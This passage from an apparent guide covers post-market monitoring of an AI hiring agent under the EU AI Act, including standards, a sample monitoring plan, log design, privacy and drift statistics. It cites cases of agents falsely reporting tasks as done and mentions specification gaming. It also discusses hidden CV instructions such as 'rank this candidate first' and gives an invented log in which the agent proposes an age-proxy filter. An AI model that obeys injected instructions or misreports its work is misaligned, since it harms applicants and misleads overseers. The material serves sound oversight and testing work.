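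On balance, the legislators gave up more certainty than they needed to. They could have made a list of elements binding and let providers choose the measurements, which would have left enough room for differences between products. For now, a provider would do best to organise its plan under the headings of Article 72 and move the content into the template when it appears. The template is not binding, but authorities will probably compare plans with it, so a provider that departs from it should record its reasons.

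The template may not be entirely voluntary for some regulated products. Paragraph 4 lets device makers and others extend their existing monitoring plans "using the template", which, read literally, makes the template a condition of that option. The legislators may have kept the old wording by oversight, and the guidance could clarify whether the template is required.

Medical device law offers a model in the meantime. In draft guidance, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2024) explains that a surveillance plan specifies which aspects of the device the maker will monitor, how often and by what methods. The methods should suit the device's risk profile, and the reasons for choosing them must be evident. A provider of an AI agent can easily forget to record the reasons, and if it sets a threshold of one percentage point without explaining it, nobody will be able to defend that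 figure two years later.

### What NIST offers

The law specifies little about what to measure in an agent. NIST's voluntary publications give more detail but do not provide a complete method either.

The older of these is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Monitoring appears in several of them. Under "govern", a company plans regular reviews, sets their frequency and assigns roles. Under "measure", it monitors the system's behaviour in production, tracks risks it did not anticipate, and gives users and affected people a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes. Under "manage", it carries out a post-deployment monitoring plan that includes overrides, incident response, recovery, changes and retirement. The company must also be able to switch off a system that no longer behaves as intended.

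Two parts of the framework are particularly useful for the hiring agent. The first covers appeals by affected people, which Article 72 does not specifically mention. An applicant's appeal may be the first sign of a fault. The second advises companies to monitor the pre-trained models they build on, which the provider needs to do because it buys its language model. But the framework leaves the measurements open, so it does not specify how far the model's answers may shift before the provider has to act.

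NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, asked why companies find this difficult. The team, at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, first drafted a list of monitoring categories from 23 papers. They then held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They expanded the literature to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by category and type of problem, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The final list has six categories, shown here with examples for the hiring agent.

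| Category | Question | Example for the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do its rankings still match those of experienced recruiters? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do calendar bookings fail when many employers use it at once? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Do recruiters understand the reasons given for a ranking? |
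| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Does it obey instructions hidden in a CV? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Does it still meet the requirements of Section 2? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Are the same people losing out at all 40 employers? |

The categories are a good check on a draft plan, because engineers tend to think first of the functions they built and whether the service is running. However, the categories don't correspond exactly to Article 72. The Act requires evidence of compliance across all of Section 2, whereas Rao and colleagues treat compliance as one of six categories. Compliance and operational monitoring also received a smaller share of attention in both the workshops and the literature. People mainly wanted to know how to measure functionality, but for compliance they mainly wanted to know what to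 measure.

The main finding for anyone writing a plan is that monitoring methods and tools lack trusted guidelines and standards. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant remarked. Others asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Participants also complained that companies ignore the uncertainty in their measurements, and that it is unclear what to do once an anomaly appears. One paper warned that performance measures can be misleading without standard metrics, and another that standards written today were unlikely to be sufficient in a year.

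NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of these findings, lists some basic questions as still open, including how often to monitor, whether the effort should depend on the level of risk, and how to combine automated checks with human ones. The Act requires monitoring to be proportionate to the risk, which answers the second question, at least in principle, but not the other two.

The study is good evidence that practitioners have no agreed methods, since people from model developers, customers, evaluators and government agencies all raised the same concern. It is weak evidence about which methods work, because the researchers collected opinions rather than testing the methods. Some of the tools now on sale also did not exist when the workshops took place in spring 2025. A provider can use the study to show that it has considered the right kinds of problem, but cannot cite it to justify a particular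 threshold.

Nannini and colleagues report that NIST has also started work specifically on agents, requesting information in January 2026 and launching an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. The topics include hidden instructions in material an agent reads, poisoned data, controls on agents, how to identify agents and manage their access to other systems, and "specification gaming", in which a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. Most of this concerns security, so it should help the provider deal with a CV that contains the hidden sentence "rank this candidate first", but it will probably not help the provider decide whether an ordinary ranking is fair.

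### European and international standards

Once a harmonised standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request.

A standard on quality management, EN 18286, is now available. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* records its approval in June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC published it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. Many guides still use its draft name, prEN 18286, and describe it as unfinished.

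CEN-CENELEC's public draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers post-market monitoring in clause 9.4, which takes up about two of its 55 pages. The clause comes between one on changes to AI systems and one on reporting serious incidents, and other clauses cover the supply chain and failures to meet requirements. This arrangement suits the hiring agent, because a bad measurement may lead the provider to change the product, report to an authority or talk to the model's supplier. An annex describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights. The provider could use it to ask organisations that represent older workers which harms to look for.

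CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates, as far as monitoring is concerned, when it says that "This standard changes everything". Smith explains that EN 18286 is meant to provide a presumption of compliance with Article 17, which concerns the company's management system. A company can follow excellent procedures and still sell an agent that ranks older people unfairly, if it chose the wrong thing to measure.

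The provider will need other standards to judge the agent itself. CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards on risk management, accuracy and robustness, bias, data, cybersecurity, and logging and human oversight. Nannini and colleagues stress that these depend on one another, so following only one is not enough. The bias standard should cover the tests and fairness metrics the provider needs for its most important measurement. The risk management draft alone had attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration by early 2026.

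CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes measures adopted in October 2025 to speed up the work, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Those drafts could also go straight to publication after a positive vote at the public consultation stage. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available in the last quarter of 2026, but only EN 18286 had appeared when the European Parliament updated its timeline on 21 October.

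A published standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the European Commission cites it. According to the *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether each standard accurately reflects the law. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its publication. If the other standards appeared at the end of 2026 and the Commission reviewed them as quickly, providers could rely on them from about spring 2027. The hiring agent's provider would then have about eight months to adjust its plan, or less if there were further delays.

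Faster drafting also raises the question of who can influence the standards. Deciding how large a difference between age groups is acceptable is partly a political choice, and it matters as much to people looking for work as to software companies. After a complaint in July 2025, the European Ombudsman examined how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability in adopting these standards. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in a decision on 25 November 2026, according to the case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026). The Ombudsman still asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

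It is uncertain how well the finished standards will suit agents. Nannini and colleagues expect each standard to cover agents as part of its own subject, and note that the risk management draft requires providers to consider autonomy and adaptiveness. They also quote a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The drafts have changed since both assessments, so both may be out of date.

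Many companies already use an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, and independent auditors can certify a company against it. Like other management standards, it requires the company to decide what to monitor, by what methods and when. But following it gives a company no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Smith reports that the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act, and it is not part of the EU's programme.

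According to Nannini and colleagues, a deeper difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risks to the organisation, whereas EN 18286 manages risks to people outside it. An employer who finds the hiring agent slow may cancel its contract, so a company thinking of its own interests will measure speed. It has less reason to check whether older applicants get interviews, because they are not its customers and may never complain. The contrast may be too sharp, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and societies, though it leaves them more discretion over how to respond. Smith notes that a harmonised standard may not let providers simply select from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

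A provider with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can build its monitoring plan on the procedures it already has for reviews, records and responsibilities. The draft of EN 18286 includes an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The provider mainly has to add the duties specific to the Act and check whether its existing measurements would reveal harm to applicants.

### A plan for the hiring agent

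The table below is a one-page plan for the hiring agent. The thresholds are invented, and a real provider would have to set its own from its conformity assessment and early experience. "Baseline" means the result recorded in the conformity assessment.

| Measurement | Source | Frequency | Threshold | Person responsible | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting rate of applicants over 50, compared with the rest | Employers' results, with age bands | Every four weeks for all employers together; quarterly for each employer | Gap of 1 percentage point overall, or 4 points at one employer | Head of data analysis | Look for the cause in memory, retraining, the model and the environment; suspend ranking if the overall gap reaches 2 points |
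| Agreement with expert recruiters' rankings | 500 fixed test applications | Monthly and before every update | 2 points below baseline | Head of engineering | Stop the update or restore the previous version |
| Applicants dropped before ranking | Action log of database queries | Weekly | One filter that the employer did not request | Head of engineering | Block the filter and rank the applicants again |
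| Notes about recruiters' preferences | 200 notes, five from each employer | Monthly | One note that refers to age or a substitute for it, such as graduation year | Product manager | Delete the note, search all employers' notes for similar ones and repeat the affected rankings |
| Rankings that recruiters change | Action log | Monthly | Half the baseline share | Product manager | Contact the employers concerned and redesign the review screen |
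| Bookings and emails that the agent reports as complete | Calendar and email server | Weekly | One false report in 1,000 | Head of engineering | Correct the records and withdraw the tool if errors continue |
| Changes in the language model | Supplier's notices and 100 fixed questions | Daily | A new version or an unexplained change in the answers | Supplier manager | Repeat the full set of tests; delay the switch where possible |
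| Preference for applications written with particular AI tools | Matched test applications of equal quality | Quarterly | Gap of 3 points | Head of data analysis | Adjust the ranking and inform employers |
| Hidden instructions in CVs | Security alerts and planted test CVs | Alerts daily, tests monthly | One instruction that the agent obeys | Security officer | Withdraw the affected tool until engineers have fixed the fault |
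| Complaints and appeals | Web form and employers' reports | Every working day | One credible report of discrimination | Compliance officer | Investigate within two working days and check whether the law requires an incident report |
| Problems that nobody expected | 50 complete tasks chosen at random | Monthly | One action that the reviewer cannot explain | Compliance officer | Investigate and update the risk assessment |

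The provider has to choose the frequency and threshold of each check together. Suppose that a fifth of applicants are over 50, as before, that the agent shortlists 20% of both age groups, and that each application is independent. Chance alone will then produce an overall gap of at least one point against older applicants in about one week in 13. A weekly check with a one-point threshold would therefore cause about four false alarms a year, and staff might well start to ignore the alarms. Over four weeks there are more applications, so chance will produce such a gap in only about one period in 400. The threshold for a single employer has to be wider because it receives far fewer applications.

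The table's information about completed actions comes from the calendar and the email server because an agent's account may be wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite experiments in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. They also argue that a written instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, since the model may not follow it. Several of the plan's actions therefore withdraw a tool through the software that connects it to the agent, and none consists of telling the agent to behave differently.

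A fairly small company can afford a plan like this. Software can do most of the counting. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each note and 15 minutes for each complete task, the monthly reading takes about 19 hours. Preparing the expert rankings will take more work, but the provider needs something similar for its conformity assessment anyway.

Commercial pressure may be a greater obstacle than cost. Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of balancing competitive pressures with necessary oversight among the barriers to monitoring. Suspending the ranking function would annoy 40 customers at once, and a manager who has to decide on the day will find reasons to wait for another month's data. Writing the threshold down in advance makes the delay harder to excuse. The person responsible also needs the authority to suspend the function without asking the sales department. If the provider changes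 a threshold, it should keep the old version of the plan with a dated explanation. Otherwise, it could raise the threshold whenever the agent exceeded it.

The provider can carry out most of this plan with its own tests and records, but comparing age groups requires data from employers. Some employers may be reluctant to share the data and others will not have recorded applicants' ages, so the provider should include terms on recording and sharing this data in its contracts before the first sale.

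## Collecting data from agents in use

Most of the measurements in the hiring agent's plan depend on records that software makes while the agent works. If the provider discovers in June that the shortlists shifted in March, it cannot find out why by rerunning the agent. By then the agent's memory will have changed, its model may have changed too, and it can do the same task differently on a second attempt. The AI Act therefore requires logs for high-risk systems, but it lets the provider decide most of what they record.

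### Duties to record, keep and report

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). It defines these events by their purpose, which is to help identify risks and substantial modifications and to support the provider's post-market monitoring and the deployer's monitoring. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so none apply to the hiring agent. Biometric logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

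The reference to substantial modifications is important for agents because a log of inputs and outputs may show that the rankings changed in March, but not that the agent had changed the week before. A provider whose agent keeps a memory and runs on another company's model should therefore log changes to both the memory and the model.

Article 12 covers what the system can record. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers in almost the same words. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

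The words "under its control" exclude any log that only the model's supplier controls, and neither article covers the supplier, because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring agent. If the provider hosts the agent, the provider controls most of the logs. If the agent runs on an employer's servers, the employer probably does.

Six months is also rather short for this product. The provider compares each employer's shortlists every quarter. If a gap between age groups opens in January but becomes clear only in the figures for April to June, an analyst will start looking for the cause in July, when a company that keeps logs for the minimum period is already deleting January's. A longer period would be better, at least for part of the log. Employers that also recruit in California need a longer period anyway because of the state's four-year rule.

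Article 26(5) requires employers to monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions and report back to the provider. If they have reason to think that the agent may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

The provider writes the instructions, so it largely decides what employers will look for. If it asks them to "watch for errors", it will hear about crashes and missed bookings. It would learn more by asking them to count the rankings that recruiters overrule, compare results by age group and report any change to the fields in the applicant database. Article 26(5) does not clearly require employers to send routine data when nothing seems wrong, so the provider needs a contract that requires it.

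Two technical standards should eventually provide more detail. According to Nannini and colleagues, prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) for all types of AI system, including autonomous, multi-step ones. ISO/IEC 24970 supports it by specifying how to record operational events for audit and traceability. In early 2026, prEN 18229-1 was a confidential working draft that had not reached public consultation, and its public scope does not specify log fields, a file format or a retention period. Providers can prepare by storing log data in separate, clearly named fields, which are easier to rearrange than free text.

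### What an agent's log needs

Current logs typically contain inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*. That may be enough for a program that scores one CV at a time. An agent's steps depend on one another, so its log also has to preserve their order and link them to a task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. Each step may be harmless on its own, but together they may leak confidential data.

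The log should identify the version of everything that shaped a step. This includes the exact model version, since a supplier may change the version behind a product name, and the version of the provider's own prompt, since one new sentence in it can change thousands of rankings. The log should also record which tools the agent had and what it was allowed to do with them. Otherwise an investigator cannot tell whether the agent chose not to send an email or was unable to.

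Memory is harder to record because the agent keeps rewriting it. A log entry that refers to "note 118" is of little use if the agent has since changed note 118. The provider can solve this by keeping the old version whenever a note changes and logging which versions the agent retrieved. A company also needs the old versions to measure how far the memory has drifted. The provider should also mark whether a note records something a recruiter did or something the agent inferred.

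For each tool call, the log should record the action the agent proposed, the action the software allowed and the effect in the outside system. It should also include blocked actions. If the agent tries 30 times in a week to filter applicants by graduation year and the software stops it every time, no applicant is harmed, but the provider learns that something is wrong. Kaptein and colleagues recommend recording which version of the company's rules applied at each step, so that a reviewer can judge the decision by the rules in force at the time.

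When a person approves an agent's action, the log should record more than the approval itself. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the evidence of oversight as a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight, which ordinary logs miss. The log should therefore include what the reviewer saw and how long the decision took.

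The following invented entry covers one step of the hiring agent's work.

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Task and step | Task 20841, vacancy 311, step 4 |
| Time | 14 March 2028, 09:42:17 UTC |
| Employer and user | Employer 17, recruiter R-05 (a code that replaces the name) |
| Agent | Release 4.2.1 |
| Model | Exact version that the supplier returned with the answer; randomness setting 0.2 |
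| Prompt | Ranking instructions, version 31 |
| Tool and permission | Applicant database connector 2.8, read only |
| Memory retrieved | Note 118, version 3: "prefers early-career candidates"; inferred by the agent on 2 February |
| Input | Reference to 300 applications in a separate store |
| Proposed action | Select applicants who graduated in 2012 or later |
| Rule check | Rule set 14: the employer did not request this filter; pause for approval |
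| Human decision | R-05 approved after 4 seconds; the screen showed the filter but not the number of people it would exclude |
| Effect, from the database | 121 applications selected, 179 excluded |
| Next step | Step 5, rank 121 applications |

An analyst can use this entry to trace the exclusion of 179 people to a doubtful note, a filter based on it and a hasty approval. The memory field links the filter to the note, so the filter doesn't look like a random mistake, and the approval field may help the provider realise that its review screen needs a redesign. The entry contains no applicant's name, age or CV, so the provider needs other data to find out how many of the 179 were over 50.

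The software that connects the agent to its tools should write the log, since an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. But Kaptein and colleagues warn that if an agent writes a script and runs it as one step, the log won't show what goes wrong inside the script unless the system records the script's individual operations. Their paper proposes a design but reports no experiments, and its example is a product of Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. The warning is still persuasive, and the hiring agent's provider can avoid most of the problem by not letting the agent run code.

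Even a good log does not guarantee that the provider can replay a decision. The Spanish data protection authority's guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026), recommends keeping the inputs, the intermediate exchanges and the settings that control randomness, so that a company can repeat a decision. This works less well with a rented model, because the supplier may have withdrawn the version that was used. The provider should therefore save the model's answers and not count on generating them again.

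### Three companies with partial records

None of the three companies in the hiring example holds all the data that monitoring requires.

| Company | What it normally holds | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Requests and answers, if it keeps them; details of model updates and faults that other customers report | The vacancy's outcome and the purpose of each request |
| Agent provider | Prompts, tool calls, memory, rule checks and rankings | The supplier's internal logs, applicants' ages and final hiring decisions |
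| Employer | Applications, interview results, hiring decisions and sometimes ages | Results at other employers and the reasons for a change in the agent |

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a provider typically cannot access the supplier's logs when it uses a model through an API (an interface that lets programs exchange requests). If the provider rents the model through a cloud company, that company is a fourth party, and the provider may have no contract with the model's developer.

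Schnurr suggests that information should then pass through the existing contracts, with the cloud company collecting what is necessary from the developer and giving it to the provider. This is more practical than asking a small software company to negotiate with suppliers it has never dealt with. But Article 25(4), which requires written agreements between providers and their suppliers, mostly does not cover agreements further up the chain. The provider's contract should therefore require the cloud company to obtain notices of model changes and forward them.

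Some information has to arrive without a request, because the provider does not know that it exists. News of a model update is the obvious example. Other information is useful only when the provider asks for it, such as the supplier's records of one suspicious afternoon. An agreement with the supplier should cover both:

- advance notice of a new model version, with a period in which both versions are available;
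- the exact version number with every answer;
- a statement of what the supplier logs, for how long, and how the provider can get access if it suspects a risk;
- prompt warning of faults found in other products that use the model;
- a named contact and a deadline for answering questions.

Schnurr reads Article 25(4) as requiring the supplier to share only information that the provider needs for a specific duty under the Act, within the generally acknowledged state of the art. The supplier can therefore refuse a demand for "all relevant logs" much more easily than a request for the records of 14 March that the provider needs to investigate an age gap under Article 72. If the supplier has trade secrets to protect, an independent third party could check the material and report the result, although the Act does not specifically provide for this.

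The agreement with employers should require each one to send interview and hiring results with a code for each application, supply counts by age band every four weeks, and report changes to its applicant database or to the other AI tools it uses. It should also settle who answers applicants' requests for their data and what happens to the logs when an employer leaves. If a departing employer takes the only copy of its results, the provider loses part of its baseline.

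### Agents that belong to other companies

These contracts cover companies that know about each other, but an agent may deal with systems whose owners have no agreement with its provider. For example, an applicant's assistant may answer the hiring agent's emails, or the agent may call a web service it selected a second earlier. Schnurr notes that the operator of such a service may not know it has become part of a high-risk system, and that a written agreement seems infeasible when the connection exists only while the agent is running.

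Suppose an employer uses one vendor's chatbot for first interviews and another vendor's hiring agent to rank applicants. The chatbot gives lower scores to people who reply slowly, and the hiring agent treats the scores as evidence of motivation. If older applicants reply more slowly on average, they will lose places on the shortlist. Both products appear to work as intended. The chatbot's log contains reply times and scores, and the hiring agent's log contains scores and rankings, so neither vendor can see the whole sequence from reply time to ranking.

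The employer is in the best position to connect the two vendors' records, because it has a contract with each. It could require both to label their records of each application with the same code, and then compare results at each stage by age group. The hiring agent's provider can help by logging what its agent received from the chatbot, including the sender and time, because an investigator who found only a score of 62 in the ranking data could not tell where it came from.

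It is less clear what one agent should pass to another when it hands over part of a task. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank whose advisory agent has seen confidential information about a deal and then asks a trading agent for help. They propose that the trading agent's answer should include at least the highest sensitivity level and any restrictions on the data, but they call the broader question of what agents should pass to each other an unsolved design problem. Their proposal also depends on a central system that observes all of an organisation's agents, and no such system observes both the hiring agent and an applicant's personal assistant.

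Schnurr would limit the duty to cooperate under Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider for the high-risk system. Otherwise, he argues, rules meant for high-risk AI would spread to ordinary web services. Large suppliers would benefit from this reading, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared. Even so, it is hard to see how a search engine could sign an agreement with every company whose agent sends it a query.

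The provider therefore has to control which services its agent can reach. The AEPD recommends a catalogue of approved services and versions, which can act as a list of permitted connections. With this list, the hiring agent could use the employer's calendar and interview chatbot but could not search the web for information about an applicant. The agent would be slightly less capable, but the provider could obtain contracts for every service on the list. No contract would cover an applicant's own assistant, so the provider could monitor only the messages between that assistant and the agent.

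### Privacy limits on the log

The AEPD treats logs as a form of memory, separate from the working memory an agent uses for its tasks. Logs protect people by allowing companies to trace and audit what an agent did, but they can also be used for surveillance and can cause considerable harm if they leak. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to process only the personal data they need for a purpose, so possible future use is a poor reason to save every CV in every log entry.

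An agent can easily duplicate data, because one application may pass through the database connector, the memory, the model and the email tool, and each may keep a copy. The risk is greatest at a shared component such as the model, whose logs can bring together data from many unrelated tasks. The AEPD therefore advises a selective "no log" policy, under which the component records only the origin and type of each request, and the company keeps the content in a separate log for each purpose.

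For the hiring agent, this would mean asking the model's supplier not to retain prompts or answers. The provider would then hold the only copy and could not get another from the supplier if its own log failed. That is probably acceptable as long as the provider backs up the log and protects it from alteration.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest a similar division inside the log. The company would always keep information about each step and make it widely available for audits. It would keep the content under stricter controls and open it only to investigate an incident. The hiring agent's entry above follows this pattern, with the applications stored separately. The AEPD also recommends replacing users' names with codes and setting expiry dates. Codes reduce the risk, but the data remain personal as long as somebody can match a code to a person.

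Applicants have rights over these records too. The AEPD expects companies to design memory and logs so that people can exercise their rights of access, correction, erasure, restriction and objection. Suppose a rejected applicant asks for erasure after two months. The GDPR makes an exception for data that a company must keep by law, which should cover the logs required by Article 19 of the AI Act. But Article 12 does not list what a hiring log must contain, so the provider cannot be sure the exception extends to the full text of the CV. A cautious provider would keep the coded record of the agent's steps but delete the CV, unless it was investigating that case. It would also have to search old versions of the agent's notes, which may mention the applicant.

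Recruiters need protection as well. The record that R-05 approved a filter in four seconds is useful evidence about oversight, but thousands of such records would show in detail how one employee spent the working day. The AEPD warns of logs that turn into "hyper-surveillance". The provider can usually report review times for groups of recruiters and look at an individual's record only when investigating a particular decision. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

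Emails also raise confidentiality issues. The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally forbids anyone other than the users to intercept or store communications without the users' consent, unless a law authorises it. The directive mainly concerns messages in transit, but the right to private correspondence also applies at work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose employer had read his messages, partly because the national courts had not established whether he had received advance notice of the monitoring. The hiring agent should therefore have its own mailbox rather than use a recruiter's. Its log can usually record the template, the delivery result and a reference to the message without copying the text, which might include an applicant's explanation of an illness.

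According to the AEPD, a provider that supplies a complete agent and handles personal data for its customer is normally a processor, which acts on the customer's behalf. But post-market monitoring is the provider's own duty, so the contract should name it as a separate purpose with its own legal basis and forbid using the same data for purposes such as marketing. The AEPD's guidance is general and comes from one national authority, so a provider with customers in several countries should check what the other national authorities say.

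### Full logs, samples and totals

A provider can collect less personal data by examining a sample of tasks or by recording only totals, and each method reveals different problems.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logging | The exact course of any task, including a rare fault | Results outside the agent, and any pattern that nobody searches for | High: content about every applicant and many recruiters |
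| Random sample of complete tasks | Common faults in context, including unexpected ones | Most rare faults and small differences between groups | Moderate: full detail about a few people |
| Aggregated analysis | Differences between groups, employers and months | Causes, individual cases and questions that nobody asked in advance | Low, unless the groups are very small |

Storage is a minor obstacle to full logging. If the hiring agent creates 12 entries of five kilobytes each per application, six months of entries will need about 31 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The main obstacles are privacy and the time people need to read the entries.

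Sampling saves reading time but often misses rare faults. Suppose the agent sends a rejection to the wrong person in one of every 10,000 applications, which comes to two a week. A random sample of 1% of applications has a 2% chance of including such a case in a given week, and about a 65% chance over a year. A full log would contain all 104 cases from that year, but somebody would still have to know what to search for.

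Aggregate counts are best for the age comparison. Each employer can count the results for each age band on its own system and send the provider only those counts, so that no individual's age leaves the employer. An average employer receives about 400 applications from people over 50 every four weeks, enough to hide individuals. If a single vacancy has only two older applicants, its counts could identify them, so employers should combine vacancies. If employers ask for ages on a voluntary form, they should also report how many people left it blank, since those who answer may differ from those who do not.

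The totals can mislead if the provider chooses the wrong categories. With a single band for everyone over 50, a rise among people in their fifties might hide a fall among those over 60. Totals also cannot show that a note about "early-career candidates" caused the gap, so the provider needs the log of individual steps to establish that.

The hiring agent's provider could reasonably keep a record of every step, without its content, for two years, and store the content separately for six months. If a rule check fails or an applicant complains, the provider can keep the content of that case for longer. It should still read its monthly random sample of 50 complete tasks, because cases selected by alarms mostly reveal faults that somebody has already thought of. The provider can keep totals that identify nobody for as long as the agent is in use, so that it still has a baseline after deleting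 older logs.

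## Detecting drift and rare failures

The provider of the hiring agent can use these logs and totals to look for rare, serious failures, such as a rejection sent to the wrong person, and for gradual changes in the agent's everyday decisions. How soon the provider finds either depends mainly on how many cases it examines and how much the results vary by chance.

### Rare failures

Suppose, as before, that the agent sends a rejection to the wrong person once in 10,000 applications. The chance that n randomly chosen applications are all free of this failure is 0.9999 to the power n, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. A reviewer therefore has to check about 30,000 applications for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 1,000 a week, this takes 30 weeks, during which the agent will make the mistake about 60 times.

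According to the statistical rule of three, if a reviewer checks n cases and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. Under the plan, a reviewer reads 50 complete tasks a month, or 600 a year. If none of them contains a misdirected rejection, the true rate could still be one in 200, or 100 applications a week. The provider therefore cannot cite a year with no observed failures as evidence that serious failures are rare.

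The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. A reviewer who misses one in five would have to check 37,500 applications, and an email to the wrong address looks normal unless the reviewer compares the address with the application. Software can make that comparison for all 20,000 applications a week and would probably find a case in the first week. The provider should therefore use software to check every case for failures it can define exactly, and have reviewers look for failures that require judgement.

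Reviewers can also look where failures are most likely. If this failure occurs only when the agent retries after an email tool error, and 1,000 applications a week involve such a retry, the failure rate among them is one in 500. Reviewers then need to check only 1,500 of these applications, which takes a week and a half. But if the provider guesses the cause wrong, the targeted sample will contain nothing useful, so part of the sample should remain random.

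### Changes in everyday decisions

To detect a change in a common decision, the provider compares two periods. Suppose the share of applicants who receive an interview offer rises from 5% to 6%. By convention, statisticians often choose a 5% significance level, which means that the test wrongly reports a change in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed. They also choose 80% power, which means that the test detects a real change of the expected size four times out of five. The number of applications needed in each period is then:

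n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.06 − 0.05)² ≈ 8,150

The first bracket reflects the chosen significance level and power, the second reflects how much each rate varies by chance, and the last is the size of the change. Because the formula divides by the square of the change, small changes take many applications to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% takes about 31,000 applications in each period.

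| Applicants compared | Applications a week | Time to collect 8,150 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all 40 employers | 20,000 | 3 days |
| People over 50, all 40 employers | 4,000 | 2 weeks |
| Everyone, one employer | 500 | 16 weeks |
| People over 50, one employer | 100 | 82 weeks |

A single employer would need more than a year and a half to detect this change among its older applicants, and the provider would probably have updated the agent several times by then. This is a strong reason for the contract to require every employer to report totals regularly.

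The agent keeps a separate memory for each employer, so combined totals can still hide a problem at one of them. The plan sets the threshold for a single employer at a gap of four percentage points over a quarter. If the agent shortlisted 18% of older applicants there and 20% of the others, the measured gap would exceed the threshold in only about one quarter in 20. A quarter without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the employer's applicants are being treated equally. Reading the agent's notes is a better check for a single employer, because one note about "early-career candidates" is enough to act on.

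The offer rate can also change when the agent works exactly as before. If an employer always interviews five people per vacancy, the rate is 5% when 100 people apply and 6% when 83 apply. Comparing age groups within the same vacancies avoids this problem. The formula also assumes that applications are independent, but applications for one vacancy compete with each other, so the provider should treat 8,150 as a rough guide.

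Even a clear change in the figures does not establish that the agent has become worse. Rao and colleagues list missing "ground truth" as a barrier to monitoring. Ground truth means reliable correct answers to compare the system with, and these often arrive late, cost too much or never exist. For example, an employer may need a year to learn how well its new staff perform, and it will never learn how well the people it rejected would have done.

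### Variation between runs

These calculations cover chance differences in who applies, but an agent's results also vary from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this by running coding agents on the same 500 programming tasks ten times per set-up. The set-ups combined three models, two versions of the software that runs the model's steps, and two randomness settings, for a total of 60,000 runs of single tasks. Nothing changed between the ten runs within each set-up, yet the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

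One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests still affect the output. Two runs often diverged within the first few per cent of the text, and these small differences led to different strategies.

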